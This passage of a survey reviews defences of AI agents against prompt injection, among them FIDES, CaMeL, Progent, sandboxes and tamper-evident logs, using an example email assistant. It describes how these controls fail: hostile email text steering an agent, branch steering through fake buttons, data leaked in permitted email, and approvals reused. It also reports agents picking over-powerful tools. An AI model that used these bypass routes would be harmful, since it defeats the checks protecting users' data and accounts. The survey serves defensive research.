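The model never read the plumber's words, so its decision is still trusted. The policy requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted attachment.

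If Ruth wants a summary, the planner can pass the variable to a second, quarantined model with no tools and forward the result without reading it. An email could still trick the second model into writing an empty or false summary. For some tasks, the planner also needs information from the text, such as whether an email proposes a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which is too little information to carry an attacker's instruction. The sender can still cause a wrong "yes", and the date that goes into Ruth's calendar will come from the email.

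Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. None succeeded against any agent with checks, once the researchers had removed harmless and wrongly scored cases by hand. They did not use the yes-or-no restriction in this test. The checks reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

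| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion fell from 84% to 42% with checks alone, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage of FIDES over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some failures were correct refusals, since many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

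The security result depends on the labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels already matched the attacks being tested. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how well someone could label a real mailbox, where a message from a genuine sender may contain forwarded text that isn't genuine.

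The labels also don't distinguish good decisions from poor ones. One banking task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The payment descriptions were hidden from the agent because they were untrusted. It judged a payment suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

### How untrusted labels spread

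A label can only get stricter as data is combined, which becomes a serious problem in long sessions. If Ruth's assistant reads one untrusted email in the morning, every later decision in the same context is untrusted. If it uses two group threads with different members, only people in both groups may read the result, and after a few more threads, Ruth may be the only person allowed to read it.

Compaction makes the spread worse. Shah and Kathrotia point out that when a harness merges many turns into one summary and labels it with the lowest trust level among them, a single web page makes the whole summary untrusted, including Ruth's own instructions. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately, tracking the source of each claim, or replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of rewriting them. Dropping the labels to avoid this problem brings back the authority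 collapse that labels on stored memories prevent.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a system built on FIDES that tries to make the planner avoid the spread. It gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, and prompts it to justify its choice before opening a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which makes that text trusted. If a colleague emails Ruth a list of ten jobs for the assistant, she can endorse the list once instead of approving ten actions.

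Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual way of measuring what such checks cost. An ordinary agent's score assumes that a person approves whatever it wants to do, while researchers have scored protected agents as if nobody were available to approve anything. They therefore counted approvals. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the averages over five runs were:

| | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with none | Total approvals in completed tasks |
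|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before each important action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when a label check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

This is a large improvement, and it partly answers the complaint that deterministic checks make agents useless. But the improvement depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed about three times as many approvals as FIDES. It also cost more to run, at about 3.9 cents per office task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.7 cents for FIDES and 1.0 cent for an ordinary agent with label checks. The researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

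On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. The user's tasks, posting a comment or upvoting a post, were simpler than most on the web because neither requires reading what strangers wrote.

In these experiments, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the legitimate requests and stop the ones that came from an attack, without having anyone make those decisions. People in the studies of permission prompts did much worse. An endorsement is also a bigger decision than an ordinary approval. If the list of ten jobs has an eleventh line that Ruth overlooks, endorsing the email gives that line the same standing as her own request. Seven careful decisions may still be safer than 52 hurried ones, but showing that would require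 a test with real users.

### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL goes further by fixing the plan before any untrusted text arrives. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, describes the system, and Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose Ruth types, "Send the boiler photo to the plumber's office. The address is in his last email."

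1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address, finds the photo and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary fixed code, runs the program. It fetches the email and records where it came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address.
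4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
5. Before the photo goes out, a policy written as code receives the tool's name, the inputs and their records, and allows or denies the call.

A hostile sentence in the email cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads the email, but it can still make the second model return the attacker's address. In 2023, Willison proposed separating the two models, and the DeepMind researchers later pointed out this gap in his design. CaMeL closes the gap with the record from step 4. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses to send the photo or asks Ruth about the address.

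The fixed plan and the policy are therefore separate protections, and a deployment can have one without the other. *MetaPI* (2026), a benchmark paper, ran CaMeL with its default policy, which allows every tool call. That left the fixed plan as the only defence, and it would not have stopped the photo from going to the wrong address. Readers need to know which policy was switched on to interpret a test result for CaMeL.

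According to Willison, the DeepMind researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark" but that prompt injection in general remains unsolved. Kolluri and colleagues, citing FIDES and CaMeL, say deterministic defences reduce the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Somebody also has to write and update the policies, which the DeepMind researchers acknowledge is a weakness. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about policies, and hopes for good defaults.

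Policies that run only when a program makes a call can also stop it halfway through. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check of the plan before the program starts. Some facts, such as the address in the plumber's email, are known only once the program is running, so the check at each call is still necessary.

### When the plan has to change

A fixed plan works for an errand whose steps Ruth can foresee. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that such plans break easily even without an attacker. An agent that repairs a program can't list its steps in advance, because each repair changes what fails next. It has to read each new error message, which may contain text from outside, and plan again. The paper calls for research on secure replanning, which it treats as an open problem.

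The planner can prepare for several outcomes by writing branches, but then an attacker may be able to choose among them. Suppose the program pays a deposit if the plumber's website shows that one is due, and otherwise only books the visit. A false notice on the page leads the agent to pay, using only steps that the planner wrote. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, calls this branch steering and demonstrates it with fake buttons. The extension guarantees that the agent stays within its plan, but not that what the agent sees is true.

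*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) introduces COBRA, a later system that completed 36 of 86 matched computer tasks, compared with 22 for the screen-operating version of CaMeL. Both used the same models, and a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. COBRA can also use "fused planning" instead of committing to a single plan. With fused planning, its first attempt succeeded on 27 of 55 tasks that had previously taken two to five attempts. COBRA still failed more than half of the matched tasks in five attempts, so it is not yet a general assistant.

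FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL here because its planner may read a variable's contents if it accepts restrictions on its later actions. But these restrictions affect the tasks that need the most freedom. An assistant told to "do whatever the plumber needs" has to read the plumber's email to know what to do, so either its later actions are untrusted or Ruth has to vouch for the email.

### What a guarantee covers

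Papers often describe these systems as provably secure, based on proofs that apply to a model of the system and assume that labels and policies are correct and that tools behave as described. Costa and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover indirect leaks. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about data that never left the mailbox.

Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 permission systems they surveyed had a proof that its enforcement code was correct. Two of them, f-secure and FORGE, have formal analyses of their designs, but nobody has verified their code. A guarantee proved for a design may not hold in the program. Kolluri and colleagues report that f-secure has a proof that attackers cannot compromise its plans, but that its practical version lets untrusted data influence those plans indirectly.

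Unverified code can still be much safer than relying on the model. An engineer can find and fix a bug in a short checking function once, and an attacker can't use persuasion to get past the function. But "deterministic" means only that the code gives the same answer every time, and that answer may be wrong. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among AI security priorities and permission frameworks for agents third.

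### Rules for tools and their inputs

The harness can enforce least privilege without labels by limiting which tools an agent may call and what inputs it may give them. Default settings rarely restrict both. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks that all controlled which tools an agent could see but did not check the inputs of individual calls by default. Under those defaults, an assistant with permission to send email could send any message to any recipient.

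Leaving the choice of tool to the model is also risky. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 models in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the models chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks each call against rules about the tool and its inputs. For Ruth's invoice, the rules could be:

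- Allow the search tool in her mailbox.
- Allow the sending tool if the only recipient is her accountant.
- Forbid deletion, and tell the agent why.

The checks are fixed code, but writing their rules by hand is laborious, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes in them. Progent can have a model draft the rules from the user's request. It can also revise them during the task, which helps when the assistant must first look up a detail, such as the address of Ruth's accountant in her contacts. After a tool call, Progent prompts a model to decide whether the result requires a change to the rules, and uses a second prompt to produce the change.

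This reopens a path for injected text, because the result the model reads may come from an attacker. The attacker would have to deceive the model at both prompts, which is harder but possible. According to Shah and Kathrotia, Progent also uses a solver, a program that logically compares the old and new rules, so that any expansion of the agent's privileges requires a person's approval. The model can still narrow the rules without approval.

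MiniScope looks for the smallest set of permissions that is enough for a task. It works with OAuth scopes and uses integer programming, a method for finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. In its simplest form, such a problem looks like this:

minimise Σ cₛxₛ, subject to Σ xₛ ≥ 1 over the scopes that permit m, for every needed operation m

Here xₛ is 1 if the agent gets scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and cₛ is the cost assigned to that scope. The condition requires that each operation the task needs be permitted by at least one granted scope.

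Ruth's assistant could read and send mail with two narrow Gmail scopes or one broader scope, and neither option obviously grants less access. Google's documentation leaves the choice to the developer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope settles such cases with its cost model, without discussing whether the best answer is unique. Whoever sets the costs in that model is therefore judging which powers are most dangerous, even though the search is exact.

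No combination of scopes can express a specific task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as sending email, while Ruth agreed to one operation with particular details. Dividing scopes more finely can't fix this, because no service could offer a scope for "the amount on this invoice". The paper's system, PAuth, derives the permitted operations from the wording of the task. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could request more than the user meant. It also recommends measuring wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks.

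Fixed code can also enforce the rule that a sub-agent's permissions must be a subset of its parent's. Labels that mark data as untrusted have to pass between the two agents as well. If a sub-agent reads a receipt from a stranger and returns the total as plain text, the parent should still treat that total as untrusted. Otherwise an attacker could pass instructions through the sub-agent. The subset rule also doesn't limit how many times an agent can use an approval. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries, delegates or restarts after a crash can use a single approval several times, getting a fresh single-use token each time. To prevent a second payment, the harness has to record, outside the conversation, how often the agent has used each approval.

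### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and other programs a process can reach. The limits apply to everything that runs inside, including scripts the agent has just written, so nobody has to work out what a command will do before running it. This makes sandboxes well suited to coding, where the effects of even a short command can be hard to predict. A sandbox can also keep credentials away from the agent. Claude Code has a setting that hides password files and variables from commands it runs in the sandbox, but someone has to list them first.

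The settings are easy to get wrong. In Claude Code, a developer can list the web domains that the sandbox may contact, but Yan found that the list doesn't block other domains unless the developer also turns on a stricter option or the organisation imposes one. Yan's own reference table of controls had been imprecise on this point, and only a later check against the documentation revealed the error. The real intrusions during Anthropic's security tests also began with a network connection that the testers believed was closed.

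A correct sandbox still has to let the agent do its job. Ruth's assistant must be able to contact her mail provider, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible-looking email. The sandbox doesn't block the email because both the program and the connection are permitted. EchoLeak got past a list of approved addresses in much the same way.

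A sandbox therefore protects whatever the task doesn't need. It can keep an email assistant away from Ruth's photos and a coding agent away from the company's live database. For the mailbox, the harness has to check what is in the message and who will receive it.

### Records that the agent cannot change

Checks depend on facts that ordinary logs often leave out, such as which approval an action relied on and where its inputs came from. Shah and Kathrotia built software that writes a record at each of the eight points where a harness moves information, from reading a web page to delegating a task. The record includes the source and labels of the inputs and outputs, the approval in use and the checks that ran.

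Each record also contains a hash of the previous one:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the value stored in the next record, so an investigator can see that the log has changed. The agent can't write to the log, so it can't add a false account of its actions.

The researchers tested the software on 240 multi-step runs, half of them normal and half with a fault inserted into each. The six kinds of fault included an injected instruction with a forged source, a user's limit lost in compaction, an approval reused after a rollback, and a sub-agent with too much power.

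| What the log recorded | Faults detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard events in the agent's operation | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers, checked by fixed code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All transfers, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks missed only cases where a summary paraphrased a user's limit and lost it without dropping any identifier that code could match. Finding those cases requires a model, as does extracting the limits. The software traced only 48.3% of faults to the right step without the records linking each output to its sources, so most of the value for an investigation comes from those links.

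Recording added a typical delay of only 12 to 82 millionths of a second per transfer, not counting checks by a model, and a thousand records take up about half a megabyte. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space because the harness has to keep the images, since a changing screen can't be fetched again later.

The detection rates are probably higher than real use would produce. Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the records, and the faults were of the kinds the records were designed to expose. A log of tool calls could hardly detect that a limit was lost in a summary, since it contains nothing about summaries. The comparison is good evidence that common logs lack necessary information, but weaker evidence of how many unforeseen faults the new records would catch. Shah and Kathrotia say that live agents in real systems still need testing.

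The design itself has several gaps. An attacker may steer the agent to an unlogged channel or flood the log with events. The design does not protect against anyone who controls the harness or can rewrite the whole store. If a commercial service hides its cache, the harness cannot confirm that a rollback was complete.

The records are also a new collection of private data. To show later why the assistant emailed the accountant, the harness may have to keep the plumber's message, Ruth's request and the text of any summary made in between. Shah and Kathrotia propose storing coded hashes where an identifier is enough and encrypting the full text where it isn't. They also want the harness to keep the conversation behind each stored memory for as long as the memory exists. For Ruth's assistant, that could mean keeping Amira's email about her brother for years because one note about a dinner came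 from it.
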